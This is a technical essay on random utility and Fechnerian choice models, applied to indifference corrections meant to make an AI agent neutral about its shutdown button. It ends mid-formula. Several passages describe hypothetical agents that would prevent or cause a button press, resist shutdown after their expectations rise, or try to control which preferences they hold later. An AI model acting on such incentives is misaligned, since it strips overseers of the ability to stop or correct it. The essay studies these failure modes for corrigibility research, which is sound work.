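# Random utility models and approximate utility representations for noisy, nearly coherent preferences

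## What an indifference correction requires of an agent's preferences

A utility function assigns a number to each of an agent's options, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to summarise choices and predict new ones. The textbook theory covers agents with perfectly consistent preferences, but few real agents meet that standard. A person may pick tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, or prefer flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A. Two approaches extend the theory to such agents. In a random utility model, each choice maximises a utility function drawn from a fixed probability distribution, so the agent's choices vary because the function does. An approximate representation keeps a single utility function and measures how far the agent's preferences depart from it.

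How precisely a utility function must describe an agent's preferences depends on what the function is used for. A rough description is enough for a market researcher forecasting sales, but one use in AI safety research requires more precision. Several researchers have proposed making an AI agent indifferent to shutdown by adding a chosen amount, called an indifference correction, to the utility of shutdown. The correction is calculated from the agent's utility function, so if the agent's preferences only roughly fit one, it is unclear whether the correction has a definite value.

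### Rankings, gambles and utility

An agent weakly prefers x to y when it finds x at least as good as y, and it is indifferent when it finds each at least as good as the other. Its preferences are complete if it can compare every pair of options in this way. They are transitive if, whenever it weakly prefers x to y and y to z, it also weakly prefers x to z. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that a utility function exists. Numbering the options from worst to best, with equal numbers for ties, gives one.

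That procedure doesn't determine how far apart the numbers should be. Three options numbered 1, 2 and 3 could also be numbered 1, 2 and 100, because both assignments give the same ranking. Economists call such a utility function ordinal. Any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good function, so the size of the gap between two options has no meaning.

Gambles supply the missing information. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), considered an agent that compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk*, a set of lecture notes, states their theorem with these axioms:

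- Preference: the agent's preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q.
- Independence: the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers "p with probability a, otherwise r" to "q with probability a, otherwise r", for any lottery r and any positive probability a.

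Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when

Σ p(c)u(c) ≥ Σ q(c)u(c),

where the sums run over all outcomes c. Each side is an expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes. The theorem also settles how much freedom remains in the numbers. Another function ũ represents the same preferences in this way if and only if ũ = au + b, with a positive. The zero and the unit are free, as they are on a thermometer, but ratios of differences are not: if the step from x to y is twice the step from y to z in one version of the function, it is twice that step in every version. Economists call such a utility function cardinal.

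If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any outcome c is the probability t at which the agent is indifferent between getting c for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability t and the worst otherwise. Cardinal utility in this sense describes which risks an agent will take. Choices among guaranteed outcomes don't reveal it, even when they are perfectly consistent.

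### The shutdown model

The shutdown problem is the task of designing an agent that shuts down on request, does not try to influence whether the request comes, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that satisfies six conditions, including transitivity, and can make a press of its shutdown button more or less likely. If the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself. This explains the appeal of indifference, since a preference in either direction leads to interference under Thornley's conditions. Thorstad argues that such results need substantial further assumptions before they support claims about existential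 risk.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, model the problem in three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁. The programmers then either press the shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and takes a second action a₂. It has beliefs about how each first action affects the chance of a press. The model uses two utility functions, U_N, which is the programmers' fallible first attempt at specifying their goals, and U_S, which rewards shutting down.

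In the simplest version, U_S equals a constant c_high for any final action that counts as shutdown and a lower constant c_low for everything else. The agent's overall utility is U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if the programmers press it. Taken alone, U_S expresses the same preferences for every c_high above c_low. Once U_S shares a utility function with U_N, the level matters, because a c_high that is too low gives the agent a reason to prevent the press and one that is too high gives it a reason to cause the press. Soares and colleagues balance the two branches by setting

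c_high = the maximum of U_N(a₁, unpressed, a₂) over all a₁ and a₂,

which is the most the agent could get with the button unpressed. An agent that takes the best first action then receives the same utility whether or not the programmers press the button. If it instead gives up some U_N to change the chance of a press, it lowers its payoff in the unpressed branch and gains nothing in the pressed one.

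A constant no longer suffices once shutdown can go better or worse depending on what the agent did first, for example if it has built machinery that keeps running. For this case Soares and colleagues add a correction f(a₁) to the pressed branch:

U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if the button is unpressed,

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if the button is pressed,

f(a₁) = E(U_N | unpressed; a₁) − E(U_S | pressed; a₁).

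Here o is the agent's observation, and E(U_N | unpressed; a₁) is the expected value of U_N given that the agent took action a₁ and the button stayed unpressed. The correction f adds the utility the agent would have expected from continuing and subtracts the utility it expects from shutdown. Because f is the same for every a₂, it cannot change which final action is best after a press. One can therefore work out the final actions first and then compute f. This keeps the definition from being circular, even though both expectations depend on the agent's final action and that action depends on U.

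It helps to abbreviate. Write V for the expected utility of continuing, S for the expected utility of shutdown before any correction, and

θ = V − S

for the indifference correction. If q is the probability of shutdown, an uncorrected agent expects (1 − q)V + qS, which varies with q whenever V and S differ. With the correction it expects (1 − q)V + q(S + θ), which equals V whatever q is. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from changing q, and in choosing its first action it behaves like a U_N-maximiser that is certain nobody will press the button.

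### Which events the expectations condition on

V and S are conditional expectations, and different papers condition on different events. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether explosives destroy an AI. The construction groups all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. For each world where X occurs, it takes the original utility, subtracts the average utility of the group's worlds with X, and adds the average for those without X. The two averages are then equal in every group, so the agent does not care about the probability of X.

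Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended this from shutdown to any change of goals. An agent maximises u, and a signal tells it to maximise v instead. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. On receiving the signal, the agent's utility function becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u),

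plus constants left over from earlier changes. The event u→v is the signal getting through, and u→u is the process blocking it. If v is the shutdown utility, the first expectation is S, the second is V, and the whole compensatory term is θ.

Soares and colleagues compare a world in which the programmers press the button with one in which they do not, while Armstrong compares a signal that gets through with a signal that a random process has blocked. The difference matters in a coin-toss example from *Corrigibility*, where U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so E(U_N | unpressed) rises to 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 in the tails case as well, so the agent expects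 twice as much from building the arm as from watching. With Armstrong's events, an agent that already knows the coin landed tails when the signal arrives gains nothing, because the coin would still show tails if the process had blocked the signal, and E(u | u→u) would be 0.

A conditional expectation also requires the event it conditions on to have a nonzero probability. Armstrong's 2010 paper recommends a quantum measurement partly for this reason, since an agent that became certain of the outcome beforehand would have to divide zero by zero. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restate the correction as an algorithm that conditions on the human's instruction, as Soares and colleagues do. Their guarantee for the algorithm assumes that both instructions remain possible whatever the agent does.

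For an agent that acts over many steps, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) conditions on the entire history up to the moment just after the change. The correction is the best expected total under the old reward minus the total that the agent's own policy is expected to earn under the new one. The paper adds that if the agent's model of the world is mistaken, designers should compute the correction with that model, not the true one. This makes sense because the agent acts on its own expectations. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) observes that all of these methods amount to giving the agent the difference between two expected values.

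Even an exact θ removes only the incentive to change the probability of shutdown. Soares and colleagues prove that a corrected agent would not accept even the smallest loss of U_N to ensure that machinery it builds obeys shutdown commands, since the correction compensates it for a bad shutdown as fully as for a good one. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses a different construction that does not require an exact equality. The agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value the action would have had if the agent had refused the update, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Any positive bonus works, although the construction still relies on numerical predictions of value.

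### Five requirements

The formula θ = V − S subtracts one average from another, which makes sense only if the agent's preferences have a good deal of structure.

V and S have to be real numbers. Armstrong notes that the compensatory formula requires bounded utility functions, or at least an agent that can only produce bounded utility, because the difference between two infinite expectations is undefined. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no single utility function from which to calculate V and S. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, points out that the continuity axiom excludes lexicographic preferences, in which no amount of a lesser good makes up for any loss of a greater one. If an agent ranked continued operation above shutdown in that way, no finite bonus could close the gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,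 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the task, and favours replacing real-valued utilities with ones that admit infinitely large differences. That may be a reasonable way to design an agent from scratch, but it means θ can no longer be an ordinary number.

The correction is also a difference in utility, so the sizes of such differences have to be meaningful. Ordinal utility only ranks options, so from the agent's preference for continuing over shutdown we can infer that θ is positive, but not how large it is.

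V and S are averages over the many ways in which continuing or shutting down could turn out, so equalising them ensures indifference only if the agent ranks gambles by those averages. The agent also faces a gamble between the two branches, with probability q of shutdown. The correction therefore needs the independence axiom, which implies that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is indifferent between all mixtures of them. Thornley's theorem assumes a weakened form of this condition. Without the condition, an agent could be indifferent between continuing and corrected shutdown and still prefer a 10% chance of shutdown to a 50% chance, perhaps because it dislikes uncertainty. It would then have a reason to tamper with the button even though θ was right.

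The continuing and shutdown branches must share one utility scale. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero and unit of each utility function free, so if U_N and U_S come from separate sources, each has its own. Suppose V is 0.5 and S is 0.25, so the correction θ = V − S is 0.25. Multiplying U_S by 4 leaves every preference within the shutdown branch intact but changes S to 1 and θ to −0.5. If the designer recomputes the correction, S + θ is still 0.5, but keeping the old correction of 0.25 makes shutdown worth 1.25, against 0.5 for continuing. A designer who builds an agent with an explicit utility function only has to keep track of the scale. When an observer has to infer the agent's preferences, however, the agent itself must have preferences over gambles that mix continuing with shutdown, since only those preferences tie the two branches to the same unit.

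Finally, whoever or whatever applies the correction must know both θ and the reference outcomes that set its scale. Rescaling the utility function to au + b turns θ into aθ, so a value of 0.25 means a quarter of the utility difference between two reference outcomes. Soares and colleagues warn that the designers may not know the expectation of U_N when they build the agent, and that it may vary wildly afterwards. In their example, an agent that starts out indifferent wins the lottery, expects much more utility from continuing, and so acquires a reason to resist shutdown. The correction therefore has to change with the agent's expectations. The obvious remedy is to let the agent compute it. On a related problem, Armstrong wrote in 2010 that humans are unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds into the groups that the method needs, and that an AI would do it much better, but that giving it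 the task is potentially dangerous.

### Why a ranking cannot fix the correction

An example shows the difference between what a ranking determines and what the correction needs. If the agent continues, it faces an even gamble between a good outcome worth 1 and a bad outcome worth 0, so continuing is worth V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Shutdown is worth S = 0.25, so θ = 0.25.

If we now replace every outcome's utility with its square root, the good outcome is still worth 1, the bad outcome is still worth 0, and shutdown is worth 0.5. The ranking is the same, but V is still 0.5 and S has risen to 0.5, so θ = 0. Other order-preserving changes give other values of θ.

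| Change to the outcome utilities | S (shutdown) | V (continuing) | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Square roots | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fourth roots | 0.707 | 0.5 | −0.207 |

If the good outcome has utility 1 and the bad outcome 0, the ranking implies only that the utility of shutdown lies strictly between them, so θ can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Someone who knows the agent's full ranking of the three outcomes still cannot tell whether the correction should raise or lower the utility of shutdown.

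MIT OpenCourseWare uses the same transformation to distinguish ordinal from cardinal utility, since u and √u represent the same preferences under certainty but very different preferences over lotteries. In the example, an agent with the original utilities prefers the even gamble to shutdown, while an agent with the square-root utilities is indifferent. The ranking leaves out only the winning probability at which each agent finds a gamble exactly as good as shutdown, which is 0.25 for the original agent and 0.5 for the square-root agent.

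### Partially coherent agents

All of this assumes an agent that gives such answers reliably. A partially coherent agent's choices fit a utility function better than chance but not exactly. It might choose x over y in four trials out of five, or rank most options in a stable order but form an occasional cycle among the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to the pairwise choices of seven language models in four subject areas, and these functions predicted on average 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Numerical judgments can be less consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models for judgments such as how much a person would pay for an item, and found large, persistent departures from any single utility function. Those judgments concern a person's preferences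 rather than the model's own, but an indifference correction is also a numerical quantity, and a utility function that predicts choices well is not guaranteed to provide it.

Partial coherence puts each requirement in doubt. No utility function reproduces all of the agent's choices, so the real-valued utility that θ requires exists only approximately, and several functions may fit about equally well. Functions that agree on nearly every ranking can still space the outcomes differently, as u and √u do, so utility differences are less certain than the order. Preferences over gambles must also satisfy the independence axiom, which an agent may violate even if it is fairly consistent about outcomes that are certain. The common scale depends on comparisons between shutdown and continued operation, and consistency elsewhere does not show that the agent makes those comparisons consistently.

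The value of θ is subject to all of these problems. Suppose the agent in the example acts on u in half of its choices and on √u in the other half. It ranks the three outcomes identically every time, so no test of its ranking would detect anything odd. But the correction that makes it indifferent is 0.25 when it acts on u and 0 when it acts on √u. An observer who averages the two functions would assign shutdown a utility of 0.375 and calculate θ = 0.125, which is wrong for every choice.

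## Random utility: choice as a draw from many preference orderings

An agent that acts on u in half of its choices and on √u in the other half fits a random utility model. Economists and psychologists use such models because choices vary even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. Strzalecki (2025) reports in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people in experiments reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether the trials are days or minutes apart. In a random utility model, each choice is still perfectly rational on its own.

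### The model and the menu

Let X be a finite set of options. A menu is any non-empty subset of X, and a stochastic choice function ρ(x, A) gives the long-run share of choices in which the agent takes x from menu A. For a menu of two options, ρ(x, y) is short for ρ(x, {x, y}). A random utility model adds a probability distribution π over the strict rankings of X and requires, for every menu A and every x in A, that

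ρ(x, A) = π(rankings in which x is the best option in A).

We can also define the distribution over utility functions instead of rankings, provided ties have probability zero, because a choice from a menu depends only on which option ranks highest. A draw is the ranking or utility function that determines a single choice.

Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, describes two interpretations of the model. Either one agent's preferences vary with a state the observer cannot see, or many people with fixed but different preferences make the choices. The mathematics is the same for both, but an indifference correction for a single agent concerns the first interpretation.

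The distribution π has to be the same for every menu. Otherwise any table of choice frequencies would fit the model, because one could give each menu A its own distribution, in which x ranks highest in A with probability ρ(x, A).

This requirement can fail even when everyone chooses rationally. Suppose half of a shop's customers prefer coffee to tea, half prefer tea to coffee, and nobody wants juice. The shop's website shows the tea drinkers only tea and coffee, but shows the coffee drinkers juice as well. In the sales data, adding juice appears to raise coffee's share from 0 to 100%. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) points out that every test of random utility jointly tests rationality and the assumption that menus are assigned independently of preferences. The paper's remedy uses how often each menu appears, which many data sets record but analysts usually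 discard. Experimenters can avoid the problem by assigning menus at random.

Random assignment doesn't help if the menu changes the agent's preferences. For example, if the presence of a shutdown option affects which utility function the agent acts on, measurements from other menus will not reveal what the agent wants when shutdown is available.

### Testing for random utility

The simplest test is regularity, which requires that adding options to a menu never raise the frequency with which the agent chooses an option already on it. Regularity holds for each draw, because an option that ranks first in a menu still ranks first when other options are removed. It therefore holds for any mixture of draws, but it does not hold for the shop's data.

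Regularity guarantees that some distribution π fits when there are three options, but not when there are four. Suppose an agent chooses a half the time from {a, b}, {a, b, c}, and {a, b, d}, but only a quarter of the time from {a, b, c, d}. Adding c or d alone doesn't reduce how often a is chosen, so in the draws where a beats b, it must also beat c and d. The agent should then choose a half the time from the full menu as well.

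Block and Marschak introduced a set of expressions in 1960 that catch such cases. For an option x in a menu A, the Block–Marschak polynomial is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) ρ(x, B),

where the sum runs over all menus B that contain every option in A, and |A| is the number of options in A. In a random utility model, q(x, A) is the probability that x beats everything else in A while everything outside A beats x. It therefore cannot be negative. In the four-option example,

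q(a, {a, b}) = 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25,

so no distribution over rankings can produce those frequencies. Falmagne proved in 1978 that the condition is also sufficient. If every Block–Marschak polynomial is at least zero, some random utility model fits the data exactly.

Falmagne's test needs choice frequencies from every menu. Ten options already make 1,013 menus of two or more. McFadden and Richter found a condition that works with any collection of menus, which Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, states as follows. Take any finite list of pairs (x₁, B₁), …, (xₙ, Bₙ), with repetitions allowed, where each xⱼ is an option in menu Bⱼ. Then

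ρ(x₁, B₁) + … + ρ(xₙ, Bₙ) ≤ the largest number of these choices that any single ranking would make.

The condition is necessary because the left side is the average, across draws, of how many of the listed choices a draw makes, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives a short geometric proof that the condition is also sufficient. If we write an agent's choice frequencies as a list of numbers, each fixed ranking corresponds to a point, and the random utility models correspond to all weighted averages of those points. These averages form a solid with flat faces. Frequencies outside the solid lie on the wrong side of some face, and each face corresponds to one of McFadden and Richter's inequalities.

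The condition is hard to apply because there are infinitely many lists to check. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) shows that many of the inequalities are redundant. A finite number would be enough, but Stoye notes that finding them is generally prohibitive. For a given data set, Border recommends using linear programming to search directly for a distribution that fits. The program has one unknown for each ranking, so ten options require 3,628,800 unknowns.

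Using only pairwise choices simplifies the data but not the general problem. Stoye reports that for up to five options, pairwise choice probabilities fit a random utility model if they satisfy the triangle inequality ρ(x, z) ≤ ρ(x, y) + ρ(y, z) for every three options. For more than five, according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), a manageable list of conditions is probably out of reach because a related problem is NP-hard.

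### Coherent draws and cyclic majorities

Consider an agent that draws one of three rankings with equal probability:

- x ≻ y ≻ z
- y ≻ z ≻ x
- z ≻ x ≻ y

Suppose that for each choice an agent draws one of the rankings x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x, and z ≻ x ≻ y with equal probability, where x ≻ y means that the agent strictly prefers x to y. Two of the three rankings put x above y, so the agent chooses x over y with frequency 2/3. The same is true of y over z and z over x. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, even though every ranking is transitive. This is the Condorcet paradox from social choice theory, where the three rankings belong to three voters.

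An observer who recorded only the agent's usual choice from each pair would conclude that its preferences are incoherent, because any single utility function must get at least one of the three majorities wrong. Border shows, however, that when all three choices in such a cycle have the same frequency α, a random utility model fits if and only if 1/3 ≤ α ≤ 2/3. The upper bound follows from McFadden and Richter's condition, which requires 3α ≤ 2 because a single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices. The Condorcet agent, with α = 2/3, is therefore the most cyclic agent of this kind that coherent draws can produce. If it chose around the cycle with frequency 3/4, no mixture of coherent preferences would explain its behaviour.

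An agent can thus have a well-defined utility function at every moment and still show a moderate cycle. For an indifference correction, it is therefore important to know which functions the agent draws and how often.

### What the frequencies leave open

With three options, the choice frequencies determine the distribution over rankings completely. The ranking x ≻ y ≻ z is the only one in which y beats z but does not come top overall, so

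π(x ≻ y ≻ z) = ρ(y, z) − ρ(y, {x, y, z}).

The same subtraction works for the other five rankings. Suppose an agent chooses x, y and z from the full menu with frequencies 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and its pairwise frequencies are ρ(x, y) = 0.55, ρ(y, z) = 0.70 and ρ(x, z) = 0.70.

| Ranking | Middle option against the last | Middle option from the full menu | Probability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
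| x ≻ y ≻ z | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| x ≻ z ≻ y | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| y ≻ x ≻ z | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| y ≻ z ≻ x | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| z ≻ x ≻ y | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| z ≻ y ≻ x | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Pairwise choices alone usually don't reveal how often an agent draws each ranking. An agent that draws all six rankings of x, y and z equally often and an agent that alternates between x ≻ y ≻ z and z ≻ y ≻ x both choose each option in any pair half the time. Their choice frequencies differ only when all three options are available, in which case the alternating agent never chooses y and the other chooses it a third of the time.

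With four options, even complete data can fail to determine the distribution. The standard example comes from a 1998 paper by Peter Fishburn. Agent 1 draws w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z and x ≻ w ≻ z ≻ y with equal probability. Agent 2 draws w ≻ x ≻ z ≻ y and x ≻ w ≻ y ≻ z with equal probability. When a menu contains both w and x, both agents choose each of them half the time. When it contains only one of the two, they always choose that one. When the menu is just y and z, they choose each half the time. Their choice frequencies therefore agree on every menu, although they have no ranking in common.

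The frequencies show how often an agent prefers w to x and how often it prefers y to z, but not whether the two preferences occur together. Suppose y is shutdown and z is an undesirable way of continuing. Two agents can have the same frequencies even if, when they prefer w to x, Agent 1 prefers shutdown to z and Agent 2 prefers z to shutdown. An observer could not tell them apart from any record of separate choices, however long.

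Researchers can restore uniqueness by allowing only certain rankings, but the restriction has to be severe. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that as the number of options grows, the fraction of all rankings that such a model can allow falls rapidly to zero.

A common way of writing the model seems to offer more. In the additive form,

U(x) = v(x) + ε(x),

v is a fixed utility function and ε is a random shock with mean zero. One might hope to treat v as the agent's real utility and ε as noise. However, if the distribution of ε is unrestricted, choice frequencies do not even determine how v ranks the options.

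Suppose an agent chooses x over y 90% of the time. One model that fits sets U(x) − U(y) to 1 in 90% of draws and to −1 in the rest. The average difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the average utility v ranks x above y. Multiplying the utility function by 19 in the draws that favor y leaves the choice frequencies unchanged, but the average difference becomes 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, so v now ranks y above x. In both models ε is the utility minus its average, so its mean is zero. The same rescaling can reverse v's ranking of any two options that the agent sometimes ranks one way and sometimes the other. Fechnerian models avoid this by using one utility function and restricting the shape of the noise.

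### Random expected utility

Gambles remove some of this ambiguity, as they did for an agent with fixed preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random expected utility*, study an agent that chooses among lotteries and draws a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function before each choice. They prove that choice frequencies fit such a model if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Monotonicity: adding lotteries to a menu never raises the frequency of one already in it. This is regularity again.
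- Linearity: if we mix every lottery in a menu with the same further lottery, in the same proportion, the choice frequencies stay the same. This is the independence axiom applied to frequencies.
- Extremeness: the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of other lotteries in the menu.
- Mixture continuity: when we mix two menus, the choice frequencies change continuously with the proportions.

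Gul and Pesendorfer also show that the choice frequencies determine the distribution over utility functions, once we fix a zero and a unit for each function. For example, for the agent that alternates between u and √u, we can set the bad outcome to 0 and the good outcome to 1 in every draw, so that shutdown is worth 0.25 under u and 0.5 under √u. If the agent must choose between shutdown and a gamble that yields the good outcome with probability t and the bad outcome otherwise, it gambles whenever t exceeds the current utility of shutdown. It never gambles at t = 0.2, gambles half the time at t = 0.4, and always gambles at t = 0.6. The frequency of gambling at each t equals the probability that shutdown is worth less than t, so varying t reveals the whole distribution of shutdown's utility.

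Lin extends this reasoning to any number of outcomes with a short proof. Choices between a fixed lottery and small variations of it reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of the outcome utilities. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, those distributions together determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

This solves the problem in Fishburn's example. Suppose w and x always differ in utility by 0.2, and y and z by 0.1. Compare an even gamble between w and y with an even gamble between x and z. Agent 1 prefers w to x exactly when it prefers y to z, so the gambles differ in expected utility by 0.15 in one direction or the other. For Agent 2 the two differences partly cancel, leaving 0.05. If we raise the expected utility of one gamble by 0.1, Agent 2 will always choose it, while Agent 1 will choose it only half the time.

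People often violate the independence axiom, which raises the question of whether uniqueness holds without it. Lin considers betweenness preferences, which relax the axiom but still require an agent that is indifferent between two lotteries to be indifferent between all mixtures of them. An indifference correction relies on this property.

Disappointment aversion is one kind of betweenness preference. An agent with a positive disappointment parameter β gives less weight to outcomes better than the gamble's overall value. With β = 1, the value v of an even gamble between 1 and 0 solves v = 0.5 × (1 + v)/2, which gives v = 1/3 instead of 1/2. If shutdown is worth 0.25, the correction falls from 0.25 to about 0.083. Lin proves that choice frequencies still determine the joint distribution of utilities and β, so an observer could in principle allow for disappointment aversion that varies between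 draws.

The result does not hold for betweenness preferences in general. With four or more possible prizes, it fails even for weighted expected utility, a narrower class in which each outcome has both a utility and a weight. Choice frequencies then still show how the agent's trade-offs around any one lottery vary across draws, but they may not show which trade-offs around different lotteries occur together in the same draw. This matters for θ because it compares two lotteries, continuing and shutdown.

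### Averaging the correction across draws

Suppose that every draw satisfies expected utility and that an observer knows the distribution exactly. The agent acts on u₁ or u₂ with equal probability. Both functions assign 0 to the bad outcome and 1 to the good one, but they differ in the values they assign to continuing and shutdown. The obvious single correction is 0.5, the average of the corrections the agent needs under u₁ and u₂.

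| Utility function | V (continuing) | S (shutdown) | θ needed | S after adding 0.5 | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Shutdown |
| u₂ | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Continuing |

As with u and √u, the average is wrong in every draw. The agent would gain 0.25 by moving from continued operation to shutdown under u₁, or from shutdown to continued operation under u₂.

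The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying u₂ by 3 changes neither the agent's preferences nor its choice frequencies, but V becomes 2.7, S becomes 0.45 and the correction under u₂ becomes 2.25. The average correction rises from 0.5 to 1.25. Other positive multiples of u₂ could give any average above 0.125.

Fixing the good outcome at 1 and the bad outcome at 0 in every draw prevents this rescaling, but other reference outcomes would work equally well. If we instead assign 1 to continuing in both functions and keep the bad outcome at 0, the corrections become 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.833, with an average of about 0.667. In the original units, this average adds 0.333 under u₁ and 0.6 under u₂. Two observers with the same complete data could therefore apply different corrections if they chose different reference outcomes.

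Ahn and Sarver (2013) explain in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* that random choices between lotteries reveal the probability of each utility function, but reveal each function only up to its own zero and unit. We therefore cannot say from these choices whether a utility difference under u₁ is larger or smaller than a difference under u₂.

Ahn and Sarver supply a common unit by adding an earlier stage of choice. Before the draw, the agent chooses which menu it will face afterwards. It values a menu A at

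Σ μ(s) max U_s(p),

where μ(s) is the probability of drawing the utility function U_s, and the maximum runs over the lotteries p in A. Menu choices alone cannot separate a likely draw from one in which the stakes are high. The later random choices reveal the probabilities, and the menu choices then reveal the stakes. Suppose u₁ favours p over q by 0.25, while u₂ favours q over p by 0.25. If the agent is indifferent beforehand between committing to p and committing to q, these units are comparable as they stand. If it prefers to commit to q, differences under u₂ count for more.

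This requires the agent to anticipate its own draws correctly, which Ahn and Sarver express as two conditions on behaviour. If adding an option makes a menu more attractive, the agent must sometimes choose that option later. If the agent will sometimes choose an option other than to break a tie, adding that option must make the menu more attractive. When an agent overlooks a possible draw, we can still infer the draw's probability from the agent's random choices, but we can't infer the draw's scale from its menu preferences.

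Even if the units of u₁ and u₂ are comparable as written, the average correction of 0.5 makes the agent indifferent between committing to continued operation and committing to shutdown, but only before the draw. That would be enough if the agent could not affect the button afterward. Once it has drawn u₁ or u₂, the table applies and the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

### A separate correction for each draw

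The alternative is to apply a correction of 0.25 when the agent acts on u₁ and 0.75 when it acts on u₂. This removes the problem of units, because tripling u₂ triples V, S and θ, so corrected shutdown remains exactly as good as continuing. Separate corrections also work for an agent that decides before the draw, since corrected shutdown and continuing are equally good under both functions and therefore under any weighted average of them.

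To choose the right correction, we need to know which utility function the agent has drawn now, and choice frequencies show only how often it draws u₂. We can sometimes identify the current draw by asking a well-chosen question. For example, if we offer the agent a choice between shutdown and a 20% chance of the good outcome, it will choose shutdown under u₁, where shutdown is worth 0.25, and the gamble under u₂, where shutdown is worth 0.15.

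The answer is useful only if the draw lasts until the agent next has a chance to influence the button. If the agent draws afresh for every choice, its answer does not help predict the next one. If it instead keeps its utility function with probability 0.8 between choices and otherwise draws again from the two, a correction based on its answer will be wrong 10% of the time. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, give an axiomatic analysis of random utility in agents that face such sequences of decisions. Choice frequencies from isolated menus do not reveal how long a draw lasts.

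A designer could avoid the guesswork by having the agent compute the correction from whichever utility function is active. This is straightforward if the agent contains explicit utility functions and a known process selects among them. If the utility functions are only an observer's summary of the agent's choices, the agent may have no active function from which to compute the correction.

Changing preferences also affect the values in the formula, because the value of continuing under u₁ depends on what the agent will do later, when it may be acting on u₂. Suppose continuing leads to one further choice, between outcomes worth 0.5 and 0.1 under u₁, and the second has higher utility under u₂. If the agent is equally likely to make that choice under either function, then V under u₁ is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the correction is 0.05 instead of 0.25. An observer who assumed that u₁ would persist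 would use the larger correction and make shutdown too attractive.

In the same example, an agent acting on u₁ could raise the value of continuing from 0.3 to 0.5 by making sure it never draws u₂. Correcting the utility of shutdown doesn't remove that incentive, so an agent indifferent to its shutdown button may still try to control which preferences it has later.

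## Fechnerian models: measuring utility differences from choice frequencies

An agent that draws a new utility function for each choice may need a new correction each time. In a Fechnerian model, the agent has a single utility function v, and its choices vary only because of noise. The larger the utility difference between two options, the more often it chooses the better one:

ρ(x, y) = F(v(x) − v(y)).

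Here F is an increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so the agent splits its choices evenly between options of equal utility. The nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner founded the practice of building scales of sensation from how reliably people notice small differences, and this model applies the same idea to preferences. The model suits an indifference correction because θ is a utility difference. If the model holds and we know F, we can calculate V − S from how often an agent chooses continuing over shutdown.

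### From noise to choice frequencies

Suppose that in the additive form U(x) = v(x) + ε(x), the shocks ε(x) are independent and identically distributed. The agent chooses x over y when ε(y) − ε(x) is smaller than v(x) − v(y). This happens with probability F(v(x) − v(y)), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two shocks. That difference is distributed symmetrically around zero because swapping the two shocks leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Requiring the same noise distribution for every option rules out the rescaling that could reverse v's ranking in the general additive model.

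The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the version with normally distributed shocks in 1927:

ρ(x, y) = Φ((v(x) − v(y))/σ),

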